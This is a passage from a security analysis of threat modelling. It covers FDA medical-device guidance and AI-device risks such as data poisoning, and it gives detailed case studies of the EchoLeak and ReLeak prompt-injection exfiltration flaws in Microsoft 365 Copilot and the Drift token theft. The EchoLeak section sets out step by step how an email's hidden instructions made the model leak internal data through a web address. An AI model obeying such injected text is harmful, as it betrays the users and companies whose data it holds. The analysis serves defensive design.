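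None of these duties explicitly requires a diagram. The FDA recommends the views as evidence of the reasonable assurance required by the second duty. A manufacturer can offer other evidence, but then has to persuade the reviewer that it is as good.

In the FDA's example of inadequate evidence, a company applies to sell alarm software for a central nursing station as equivalent to a product already on the market, but the software lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more test data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably decide that the two products are not equivalent. A company therefore takes a risk if it ignores the recommendations and offers no alternative.

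### An ankle monitor as an example

The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) contains an example device that can make the views easier to follow. MITRE wrote the playbook with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), after training sessions led by Adam Shostack. The FDA paid for it, but it is not agency guidance, and it predates section 524B.

Its main example is a fictional ankle monitor that a patient at risk of a stroke wears at night. The monitor sends readings over Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone, which uploads them each day to the manufacturer's cloud service. An algorithm there analyses the readings, and the patient's doctor views the results in a web browser. The monitor helps predict a stroke but doesn't raise an alarm if one occurs.

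The first data-flow diagram contains only the monitor, the app and the cloud service, but it already shows that the monitor never communicates directly with the cloud. A second diagram adds the doctor's computer and the app store. MITRE and MDIC then draw trust boundaries around the monitor, the app and the cloud service, and leave the phone outside. The manufacturer's app therefore runs on a machine that the manufacturer doesn't control.

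A second, more detailed diagram of the monitor adds a boundary inside the device, between its external connections and its core operating system. This boundary prompts analysts to ask whether the monitor would keep working if its Bluetooth software crashed. The diagram also shows physical ports with no arrows attached. MITRE and MDIC suggest adding the technician or factory process that uses these ports, so that nobody overlooks them later.

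MITRE and MDIC then applied the STRIDE checklist. The first round identified six threats to the monitor, including a fake app that collects readings and an attack that drains the battery. It identified none under repudiation or information disclosure, although both commonly affect running software. MITRE and MDIC took the two gaps as a sign that the analysis was unfinished.

### The four views

The FDA recommends at least four types of view. The right-hand column applies them to the ankle monitor.

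| View | What it should show | For the ankle monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its internal and external connections, including update servers, hospital and home networks, intermediaries and cloud services | Monitor, phone, home Wi-Fi, app store, cloud service and doctor's computer |
| Multi-patient harm | How the system resists or responds to an attack that could harm several patients | The cloud service, which analyses every patient's readings |
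| Updateability and patchability | The whole route by which software updates reach the device | New firmware, which reaches the monitor through the phone app |
| Security use case | Each function through which a security failure could affect safety or effectiveness | Pairing with the phone, the daily upload and the doctor's login |

Each view needs diagrams and explanatory text. It should mark boundaries, important user roles and outside interfaces, and connect the parts of the system to security requirements. If a type of view doesn't suit a device, the manufacturer should explain why. A device with a single USB port may need only one drawing for each of the first three types, while a networked device may need many.

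The global system view most resembles the physical diagram of the note-taker. The FDA accepts that a complex system may have too many flows for one drawing and allows additional views to show the details.

For the update view, the agency gives the example of a clinic machine that programs heart implants. The view has to show an update's whole path from the manufacturer's server to that machine. The path will probably include equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control, so the design has to protect the update the whole way. The ankle monitor has the same problem with the patient's phone. The monitor could, for example, refuse any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature.

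Security use case views should cover the states a device can be in, such as starting up, standing by, delivering treatment or sounding an alarm. Data-flow diagrams show these states poorly. MITRE and MDIC point out that other kinds of diagram show them better but tend to capture how the designers intend the system to behave, which may differ from how it behaves in practice.

The FDA leaves the choice of diagram open. It names data-flow diagrams, state diagrams (which show a system's possible conditions and what moves it between them), swim-lane diagrams (which show the steps in order, with a lane for each participant) and call-flow diagrams (which show the messages exchanged). A data-flow diagram seems the natural choice for the global system view, while a swim-lane diagram would suit the pairing of the monitor with the phone, where the order of the steps matters.

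The agency also asks for tests of the controls against the threats in all four views, and for evidence of the manufacturer's "boundary analysis", including the reasons for its assumptions about boundaries. Having to justify each boundary makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide crossings by drawing a larger boundary around them.

### The list for every communication path

Appendix 2 of the guidance lists what a manufacturer should record about each path between two assets in a security use case view. An asset here is a device, app, server or piece of network equipment. The list overlaps with the crossing summary but is more detailed on most points.

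| What the FDA asks for on each path | Nearest column in a crossing summary |
|---|---|
| Whether the path carries data, code or commands, and of what type | Data |
| Protocol, version, and port, channel or frequency | Control, in part |
| Method of authentication, strength of keys, and how passwords and keys are created, stored and transferred | Control, in much less detail |
| Handoffs, such as from Bluetooth to Wi-Fi, and how the content stays protected during them | None |
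| Intended behaviour when something goes wrong, such as a connection that breaks during a transfer | None |
| Unused interfaces and dormant functions | None |
| Links from the diagram to hazards, controls and tests | Evidence, but without the hazards |
| Evidence for security claims and assumptions | Evidence |
| No item | Retention |

The split into data, code and commands matters more for a device than for a note-taker. The ankle monitor sends readings to the phone over Bluetooth, and receives new firmware and commands to erase stored data over the same link. An attacker who intercepts the readings learns about one patient's health, but one who can send firmware controls the monitor. A crossing summary for a device should list data, code and commands in separate rows, even when they share one wire or radio link.

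Handoffs are easy to miss in a table of crossings. The rows for "monitor to phone" and "phone to cloud" could both correctly record an encrypted connection. But if the phone app decrypts the readings and encrypts them again before sending them on, neither row shows that they are readable on the phone in between.

The regulator asks how a device behaves in error cases, which DeMarco had told analysts to leave aside. The manufacturer of the ankle monitor, for example, would have to say what happens if the phone loses power halfway through a firmware update.

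The FDA also counts indirect paths, in which data pass through at least one other asset. In the ankle monitor's second diagram there are five assets: monitor, app, cloud service, app store and doctor's computer. Five assets make

5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs.

Only four of these ten pairs connect directly. The other six, such as the monitor and the doctor's computer, connect through something else. A crossing summary lists only direct flows, so readers would have to piece together the longer paths themselves. Some pairs carry no useful traffic, but a few of the indirect ones matter a great deal, including the route from the patient's ankle to the doctor's screen.

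The FDA's list does not include retention. The agency mainly considers whether a device is safe and effective, and how long a server keeps old readings seldom affects that. Retention does affect data exposure, so a manufacturer that wants one table for both safety and data exposure should keep the retention column and add columns for type of content, behaviour on failure, hazard and test. That is a lot of detail to work through, and researchers have interviewed medical-device experts about how they look for threats in practice.

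### When one attack reaches many patients

The multi-patient harm view makes a data-flow diagram part of a safety argument. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors on the same network that all restart at once. The monitors stop reading vital signs, and there are not enough staff to watch all the patients.

Nothing confidential has to leak for this to happen, so a search for data exposure would not find it. The argument runs in steps:

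1. All the monitors accept traffic from the same network.
2. A certain message on that network makes a monitor restart.
3. One attacker can therefore restart all of them at about the same time.
4. The staff on duty can't watch every patient without the monitors.
5. Some patients therefore go unwatched, and one of them may deteriorate without anyone noticing.

The diagram supports only the first step. The second needs a test of the monitors, and the fourth depends on how hospitals staff their wards. A manufacturer can break the argument in several places. It could make the monitors reject messages from unknown senders, or design them to keep measuring and sounding alarms when the network behaves abnormally. The view should show which of these defences exist and where they are.

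A little arithmetic explains why the agency wants a separate view for this. Suppose a ward has 20 monitors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of restarting by itself during a shift. If the restarts are independent, the chance that two particular monitors both restart in the same shift is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000,

and the chance that all 20 do so is too small to consider. An attacker who sends the same message to every monitor makes that calculation irrelevant. The chance of losing all 20 is then roughly the chance that somebody carries out the attack and that it works. The FDA notes that risks to several patients may need a different assessment for this sort of reason.

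The ankle monitor carries less immediate danger because it doesn't raise alarms. But all its patients depend on the same cloud service. If someone altered the algorithm there, every patient's stroke estimate could be wrong on the same day, and doctors might delay treatment that some patients needed.

### Two risk assessments and a hostile network

The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess safety and security risks separately. Safety risk assessment under the international standard ISO 14971 covers injury, damage to property or the environment, and delayed or denied care, and it normally considers how likely each failure is. The FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past data or modelling, so security risk assessment is based instead on how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

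Safety and security assessments can rate the same fault differently. If a rare combination of button presses makes a pump freeze, a safety assessor may accept the fault because it hardly ever occurs. But an attacker who learns of it can trigger it repeatedly. The agency therefore wants manufacturers to describe how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. It also warns that a control for one kind of risk can create the other kind. For example, locking a device after three wrong passwords keeps out an intruder but might also keep out a nurse in an emergency.

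A threat model should state its assumptions. The FDA gives the example that hospital networks are "inherently hostile", and recommends assuming that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The advice is strict, but it makes sense because a manufacturer can't inspect the network of every hospital that buys its device.

This assumption changes the diagram. Suppose a manufacturer supplies both a bedside device and the server that collects its readings, and the readings travel over the hospital's network. The better diagram shows the network as an element in its own trust zone, so the readings cross a trust boundary when they enter the network and again when they leave it. If the analyst instead puts the device and server in one zone and draws an arrow between them, the diagram shows no crossing.

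Altering, replaying and dropping messages call for different controls. Authentication lets the receiver detect an altered message. A number or time stamp on each message lets it detect a replay, such as when an attacker records a command to silence an alarm and sends it again later. Cryptography cannot recover a dropped message, so the device needs a safe way to behave without it. An entry of only "encrypted connection" in the control column does not establish that any of the three attacks is controlled.

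### What the FDA and AAMI have published on AI devices

The February 2026 guidance covers devices that contain AI, but none of the four views is specific to them. Manufacturers have to look for AI-specific material in several other documents, which differ in status.

The most relevant document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025 as a draft for comment and apparently still a draft. MedTech Dive reported that by April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, had told a conference that the agency planned to issue a final version. In an agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority lists.

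In the draft, the FDA lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or make worse, and most of them correspond to particular flows. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false records to the training data through the flow into the training store. In evasion, an input crafted to make the model give a wrong answer arrives through the flow that carries the patient's data. An attacker may also be able to copy a model, or work out details of its training data, just by sending it questions and studying the answers. The FDA asks for at least one security use case view that covers the AI, but doesn't describe what it should contain. A manufacturer could reasonably start with these three flows.

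In the draft, the regulator also asks how the manufacturer prevents data leakage, including how it controls access, uses any encryption, and removes identifying details from sensitive data. These are the topics a crossing summary covers best.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is final guidance. Under such a plan, the agency agrees in advance to certain changes, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application each time it retrains a model within agreed limits. The plan describes which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. An earlier version from December 2024 added a section on version control, according to the regulatory news service RAPS (2024).

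The fourth document, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), comes from a standards body, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The 26-page report is also known as CR515. AAMI chose this shorter format because it considered the subject urgent. ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* describes the report as a supplement to SW96, AAMI's general standard on security risk management. The report covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, from data collection through maintenance.

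*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 15 types of threat in CR515, including poisoned training data and compromised machine-learning libraries from outside suppliers. The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026 (Arnett, 2026). Recognition lets manufacturers cite the report in an application but does not require them to follow it.

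These documents already seem to affect reviews. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA security questions about AI devices, on topics such as data poisoning and access to personal data. Some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products whose only connection was a USB port. This is one firm's impression of its clients' cases, but it fits the FDA's broad interpretation of which devices can connect to the internet.

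### Training data, model updates and a third-party model in the views

If the ankle monitor's algorithm were a model trained on past patients' readings, the manufacturer's views would have to include several flows that the playbook doesn't show.

| Item | Where it belongs | What the drawing shows | What the drawing leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Update view, extended back beyond the update server | Who supplies the records, and each boundary they cross on the way to the training process | Whether the records are correct |
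| Retrained model | Update view and multi-patient harm view | The route of the new weights into the cloud service | How the model's answers have changed |
| Another company's model | Global system view | Readings that go to that company and estimates that come back | What the company trained it on, and when it changes |
| Monitoring data | Global system view and a security use case view | Readings and later diagnoses that go back to the manufacturer | Whether the model is getting worse |

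The FDA's views describe a device in use, so they can easily leave out training data. The data fits best in the update view. In the agency's example, the update route begins at the update server, because the manufacturer's own engineers write ordinary software. A model comes partly from its training data, and anyone who can alter that data can influence the model. The route should therefore begin with the hospitals or other sources that supplied the records.

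The new weights are hard to classify under Appendix 2 because they are stored in a file like other data but determine what the software does, as code does. It is safer to treat them as code and check on arrival that they come from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed them. In this example, the update goes to the cloud service, not to the device on the patient's ankle. The multi-patient harm view should include the update because it changes every patient's estimate at once.

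The February 2026 guidance fits retrained models less well. The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter architecture, software structure or connectivity among those "unlikely" to affect cybersecurity, and manufacturers can submit much less documentation for them. A retrained model would often qualify, because every arrow in the device's diagram stays the same. But if someone has poisoned the new training data, the model may contain a hidden flaw that no view of the device would reveal. The FDA still considers known security concerns whatever the change. A careful manufacturer could go further and treat any new source of training data as a change in connectivity, because it adds an arrow to the extended update view.

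Monitoring adds a flow in the other direction. In the draft, the FDA encourages manufacturers to watch for falling performance after sale, for example when the patients or the input data change. To do this for the ankle monitor, the manufacturer would probably need doctors to report which patients later had strokes. That information is more sensitive than the nightly readings, so monitoring would increase data exposure even though it is intended to make the device safer. The new flow needs its own row in the crossing summary.

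A model owned by another company is the hardest case. If the cloud service sends readings to the model over the internet, the software bill of materials may omit it, because the bill lists the device's components and the model runs elsewhere. The global system view should show the model, since that view includes cloud connections. The FDA also asks manufacturers to plan how they would replace third-party software if support ended, and a manufacturer that only rents access to a model has no copy to keep using.

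In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or images). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper isn't guidance and sets no expectations. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Comments closed on 19 October.

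Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the ways a GenAI-powered device can change after sale, including a new underlying model, new prompts, and new ways of retrieving documents. A data-flow diagram would show a new source of documents as a new store and arrow, but it would look the same if the prompt changed or the supplier replaced the model with a newer version under the same name. The crossing summary can help a little if it records the model's version and the contract requires the supplier to announce changes.

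The manufacturer may also be unable to find out what data the model was trained on. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many devices use outside models with little information about their training data or design, which makes it hard to tell whether an error comes from the device or the model. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's paper raises the idea of a "master file" for such models. If it works like the master files the FDA already accepts for other components, the model's developer would send confidential details directly to the agency, and device manufacturers could refer to the file without seeing it.

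In a crossing summary, the evidence entry for the model would then point to a document that the regulator can open but the manufacturer and the hospital cannot. That is better than relying on the supplier's terms of service alone, but it would not settle whether the device is safe. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

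## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It answers employees' questions using retrieval, which means it fetches documents or messages and adds them to a language model's input. In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw they named EchoLeak that could let an outsider steal a company's internal data by emailing one employee, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack came through an ordinary mailbox, which most analysts would draw well inside the company's trust zone.

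### The flaw and its repair

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, reports that Microsoft had a fix ready in April but delayed it when its engineers found further vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and no way to inspect it.

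The flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a lower score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score includes the entry "scope unchanged", meaning the harm stays within the security authority of the flawed component. Under the standard formula, changing that entry would raise the score to 8.6. The severity score therefore depends partly on whether the rater thinks an attack crosses a boundary.

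No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft said so in its disclosure, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported, and the US cybersecurity agency's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reads "Exploitation: none". Microsoft runs the servers, so outsiders have to rely largely on its word.

### The path of the data

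Reddy and Gujral assume an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and cannot put questions to Copilot. The attacker can only send email, and the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally for normal work. An attack then passes through seven stations:

1. An outside sender writes an email that contains instructions for the model.
2. The email arrives in the employee's mailbox and stays there.
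3. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and retrieval fetches the email along with internal documents.
4. Copilot combines the question, the email and the documents into a single model input.
5. The model follows the email's instructions and writes an answer containing a web address with internal data in it.
6. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests that address.
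7. An outside server receives the request, and the data with it.

This is prompt injection through retrieved text. Microsoft had filters at several of these stations, but they didn't stop the researchers.

Itay Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the original account from Aim Labs, that anything in the model's input could leak, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. He also thinks that no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

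### The usual diagram

Microsoft describes Copilot's architecture as placing each customer's "tenant", the customer's own area of the cloud, inside a single service boundary. Customer data stays inside that boundary, and Copilot reads only what the signed-in employee is allowed to read. An analyst who followed this description would probably draw one box for the company, containing the mailbox, the document stores, a process that assembles the input, the model and the employee's browser.

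| Flow | From and to | Crossing by storage place? | Who wrote the content | Crossing by author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Outside sender to mailbox | Yes | Outsider | Yes |
| E2 | Employee to input assembly | No | Employee | No |
| E3 | Mailbox to input assembly | No | Outsider | Yes |
| E4 | Document stores to input assembly | No | Colleagues | No |
| E5 | Input assembly to model | No | Outsider, employee, colleagues | Yes |
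| E6 | Model to browser | No | Derived from all of these | Yes |
| E7 | Browser to outside server | Yes | Derived from all of these | Yes |

The middle column shows the usual test applied to the two ends of each arrow, which gives two crossings, E1 and E7. An analyst could easily leave out E7, because loading a picture from an outside server is not a step in answering a question. Without E7, the only crossing is the arrival of an email, which happens thousands of times a day.

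On this diagram E3 looks the same as E4, because both carry text from a store in the company's zone to a process in the same zone. Even if a stricter analyst gave Microsoft its own zone because it runs the servers, E3 and E4 would still be under the same controls, and nothing would distinguish the outsider's email from the company's documents.

### Labelling flows by author

A second diagram of the same system keeps every element and arrow but labels each flow by who wrote its content. For a flow f, let A(f) be the set of zones whose people wrote any part of it. When a process combines several inputs, its output takes all their labels:

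A(output) = A(input 1) ∪ A(input 2) ∪ …

A flow f from s to t is then a crossing by author when A(f) contains any zone other than zone(t). The last column of the table shows five crossings under this test. E3 is now one of them, because an outsider wrote the email. E5 is a single arrow that carries text from two zones into the model.

*SPA* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, uses a similar rule. It gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which records who may read the data, and an integrity label, which records how much the system may trust it. A model's output inherits the strictest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. The data-exposure search in the note-taker example used only the confidentiality half of this rule, so it could show where a patient's words might end up but not whose words might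 influence the result.

Ordinary data-flow diagrams can be extended to carry such labels. *xDECAF* (2026), an analysis framework, attaches labels to data, passes them along the diagram's flows, and checks each flow against constraints that the analyst writes. For Copilot, the analyst could sensibly forbid anything derived from both an outsider's text and internal documents from flowing to an outside server, a constraint that E7 would violate.

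Finding out who wrote a text is harder than finding out where it is stored. If a colleague forwards a customer's email, the sender is inside the company but the author is not. Employees also paste web text into internal documents. The prompt itself can come from an outsider. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes a later vulnerability in which an employee who clicks on an attacker's link sends Copilot an instruction that the attacker wrote. On a diagram of that attack, E2 would start at the employee but need an outside label.

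Treating all content of unknown origin as an outsider's is the safe choice. But in a company that exchanges documents with customers every day, most data stores would soon have the outside label, and the label would no longer help analysts decide which flow to fix first.

### LLM scope violation

Ravia calls the core of the attack a large language model (LLM) "scope violation". He defines this as a case where an attacker's instructions, arriving through untrusted input, make the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it.

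This explains why Copilot's permission check did not help. The check correctly establishes that the employee may read the documents, but it doesn't test whether the outsider who told the model what to do with them may read them too. On the diagram with author labels, a reviewer can look for any model whose input combines one party's text with data that party has no right to see. In Copilot this happens where E3 and E4 meet.

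Ravia wants a specific term because he thinks specific terms lead to specific defences. His example is the stack overflow, a type of memory error. Once programmers distinguished it from other memory errors, they could build a targeted protection against it.

In a short comment on Ravia's account, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Simon Willison argues that the pattern is not new and doesn't need a name. In his view the cause has always been that all text reaches a model in a single sequence, as Zhou and colleagues describe. He seems right about the cause, but the term is still useful because it describes a combination of inputs that a reviewer can find on a diagram before anybody attacks the system.

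### Willison's three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data from a system built on a language model. An analyst can check for each one on a diagram.

| Condition | What to look for on the diagram | In Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | An arrow from a private store into the model's input | E4 |
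| Exposure to untrusted content | An arrow into the same input whose content an outsider could have written | E3 |
| A way to send data out | Any path from the model's output to an outsider | E6, then E7 |

On the usual diagram without E7, the analyst would find only one of the three conditions, the private data. The email would look like internal content, and the answer would appear to stop at the employee's browser. Adding author labels and E7 shows that the system meets all three conditions.

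The route by which data can leave is the easiest condition to overlook. Willison's examples include an API call, an image that loads automatically and a link for the user to click. Microsoft (2025) adds covert channels. If an attacker can observe whether the model has used a certain tool, the model can leak one bit of information by using it or not.

Data can also leave a system in several steps. In May 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described a leak in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. When the user opened such a message, it could leak data by loading images from outside websites. The flow from the agent to the inbox stays within the company, so a reviewer has to follow the path one step further to find where data can leave.

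A system can pass Willison's test and still be dangerous, because his three conditions cover only data theft. Microsoft also lists harms that don't require a way to send data out, such as an assistant sending phishing links to the user's colleagues or running an attacker's commands with the user's privileges.

The test doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed either, and opinions differ on how much that matters. Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests but does not try to stop injected instructions from reaching the model.

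Others have more confidence in the models. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode that checks the agent's actions automatically. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 720 independent failures is (1 − p)^720, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 0.4%, so the test cannot rule out a success rate of 1 in 250. The attempts also reused 72 scenarios, so they were not independent, and a real attacker can invent new ones. The result is good evidence about the control on a data flow, but the flow still belongs in the diagram.

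### The defences and a second round of flaws

In July 2025, soon after the EchoLeak disclosure, Microsoft described its defences against injected instructions. It distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Each defence acts on a specific part of the data-flow diagram.

| Defence | Where it acts | Kind |
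|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | E3 and E5 | Probabilistic |
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | E3 | Probabilistic |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels that limit which documents Copilot uses | E4 | Deterministic |
| Blocking known ways to send data out | E7 | Deterministic |
| Asking the user to approve an action, such as sending an email | After E6 | Depends on the user |

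Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but said that detecting injected instructions deterministically was still an open research problem. Both defences on the outsider's text are therefore probabilistic. Firm guarantees apply to the documents and the exits, and a guarantee about one exit does not cover the others.

Later findings showed the weakness of this approach. On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more ways to steal data from Copilot through an outsider's email, which it called ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one sent the data out through Bing, another through Microsoft's background processing of documents that Copilot had created, and the third through the environment in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft had patched all three between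 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

A diagram of ReLeak would have the same E1 to E5 as before, with three new arrows to the outside. A new product feature can add such an arrow at any time, and the mixing of authors on E5 remains. Some newer designs address the mixing itself by enforcing labels while the system runs. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes one that the company released for developers in May 2026.

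### Semantic gaps at trust boundaries

Copilot's permission check worked correctly and still left the company exposed. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, published in July, argue that many security incidents have this form. They consider an artifact A, such as a message, a login token or a software update, that passes from domain i to domain j. The receiving domain checks the artifact, and a successful check establishes a set of facts, Φ(A). To process the artifact safely, the domain needs certain requirements, R_j(A), to hold. A semantic gap exists when the artifact passes the check but

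Φ(A) ⊭ R_j(A),

which means that the facts do not guarantee the requirements.

Their main example is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. Attackers got into the system that built the company's software and inserted a backdoor into its updates, which about 18,000 organisations installed. Each update had a valid signature, which proved that it came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since the signing, but not that the company had built it from the intended source code.

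Kim and colleagues sort the gaps into four dimensions, according to what the receiver still doesn't know after the check. These dimensions fit EchoLeak fairly well, though Kim and colleagues didn't analyse it, since they collected only incidents with public evidence of real exploitation.

| Dimension | What remains unknown | In EchoLeak | Share of the 75 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is really behind the artifact | The employee may read the email, but its author has no right to direct Copilot | 64 (85.3%) |
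| Spatial | Where the artifact can reach | The web address in the answer is valid but leads to the attacker | 62 (82.7%) |
| Temporal | Whether a fact is still true when the receiver relies on it | No clear gap | 40 (53.3%) |
| Interpretation | What behaviour the artifact causes | Text that a person would merely read acts as an instruction | 59 (78.7%) |

The counts come from public reports of incidents between 2014 and 2025. Kim and colleagues started with 81 candidates and dropped six in which the exploited boundary had no such check by design. They assigned a dimension only if the public record showed that the artifact crossed a boundary and passed the receiver's check, and that the attack relied on something the check had not established.

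This is useful evidence that a serious breach can occur even when a check succeeds, in fields as different as phone software and cloud services. But the percentages do not show how common such gaps are, because Kim and colleagues selected only incidents where an attack had succeeded despite a check, which leaves out systems with the same gaps and no breach.

The dimensions also don't separate the incidents very well. The four counts add up to 225, an average of three per incident. Five incidents have one dimension and 14 have two, so the other 56 must have three or four. The dimensions therefore work better as four questions to ask about every crossing than as a way to classify attacks. Kim and colleagues concede that two analysts might find different gaps in the same design, and they have applied their method only to past attacks.

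EchoLeak fits the definition only in part. The permission check worked correctly but left a semantic gap. But some of Microsoft's filters missed cases they should have caught, and Kim and colleagues would count those misses as errors in the checks, which their definition excludes.

Under their definition, components belong to the same domain if they share a security policy and security assumptions, which can include assumptions about incoming artifacts. A mailbox only has to store text, whereas a language model may act on it. An analyst could therefore put the mailbox and the model in different domains even though the same company controls both, and E3 would then cross a boundary. A trust zone defined only by who is in control and which access rules apply hides this difference.

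### The notation and its use

The notation is partly at fault. A standard data-flow diagram has no way to show who wrote the data on an arrow, and, as Sion and colleagues described, it doesn't separate data from code. An analyst could follow every rule of the notation and still produce the usual diagram, in which E3 looks harmless.

Still, the ordinary symbols were enough to show the danger. Eleven months before Aim Labs reported the flaw, Brauchler (2024) advised designers in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* to treat a language model as a possible attacker, especially if it handles untrusted data. An analyst who took this advice could have drawn a trust boundary around the model, and both E5 and E6 would have crossed it. Leaving out E7 is likewise the analyst's mistake, because the notation has always had a symbol for a flow to an outside party.

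There is also a limit to how much a better diagram would have helped. Microsoft filtered both injected instructions and outgoing links, so its engineers evidently knew that outsiders' text could reach the model and that data could leave through an answer. EchoLeak succeeded because those filters were not good enough, not because a diagram left out a data flow.

The common habit of drawing zones around storage places seems to be the larger problem, since analysts can correct it without changing the symbols. The crossing summary needs a similar correction, because a table made from the usual diagram would have no row for E3. Adding an "author" column, and a row for every crossing by author, would put E3, E5 and E6 in the table. The E3 row would then list a filter that works most of the time as the control and a test result as the evidence. A buyer could see that this protection is weaker than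 the encryption and permissions listed in the other rows.

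## The Salesloft Drift breach: stored access at a supplier

Researchers found EchoLeak before any known attacker did. Two months after its disclosure, thieves copied customer records from hundreds of companies through another AI product, a website chat agent called Drift. They stole the credentials that gave Drift access to its customers' databases, so they didn't have to trick its model.

Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, which companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect the details of potential buyers. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. The connection used an OAuth token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password to show that somebody has approved its access. Anyone with a copy of the token can usually use it.

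### The theft

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, an intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers queried cases (support requests), accounts, users and opportunities (possible sales). They then searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

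Google's report doesn't give the number of victims, but Austin Larsen, one of its writers, told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both may be right, since 700 could be a small share of Salesforce's customers and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

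Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, described its own breach in detail. It had used Drift to let website visitors contact it. An attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, studied how the records were organised, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers' programs use to control their Cloudflare services.

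Salesforce states in its *Security Advisories* that the breach did not come from a flaw in its core platform. Its servers received valid tokens and answered the queries.

### The usual diagram

Drift's help article *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My* describes what normally passed between Drift and Salesforce. Drift sent leads (possible buyers), contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce. On some plans, Salesforce sent lists of accounts to Drift. An analyst working from this description would have drawn the first three flows below.

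| Flow | From and to | Data | On the usual diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
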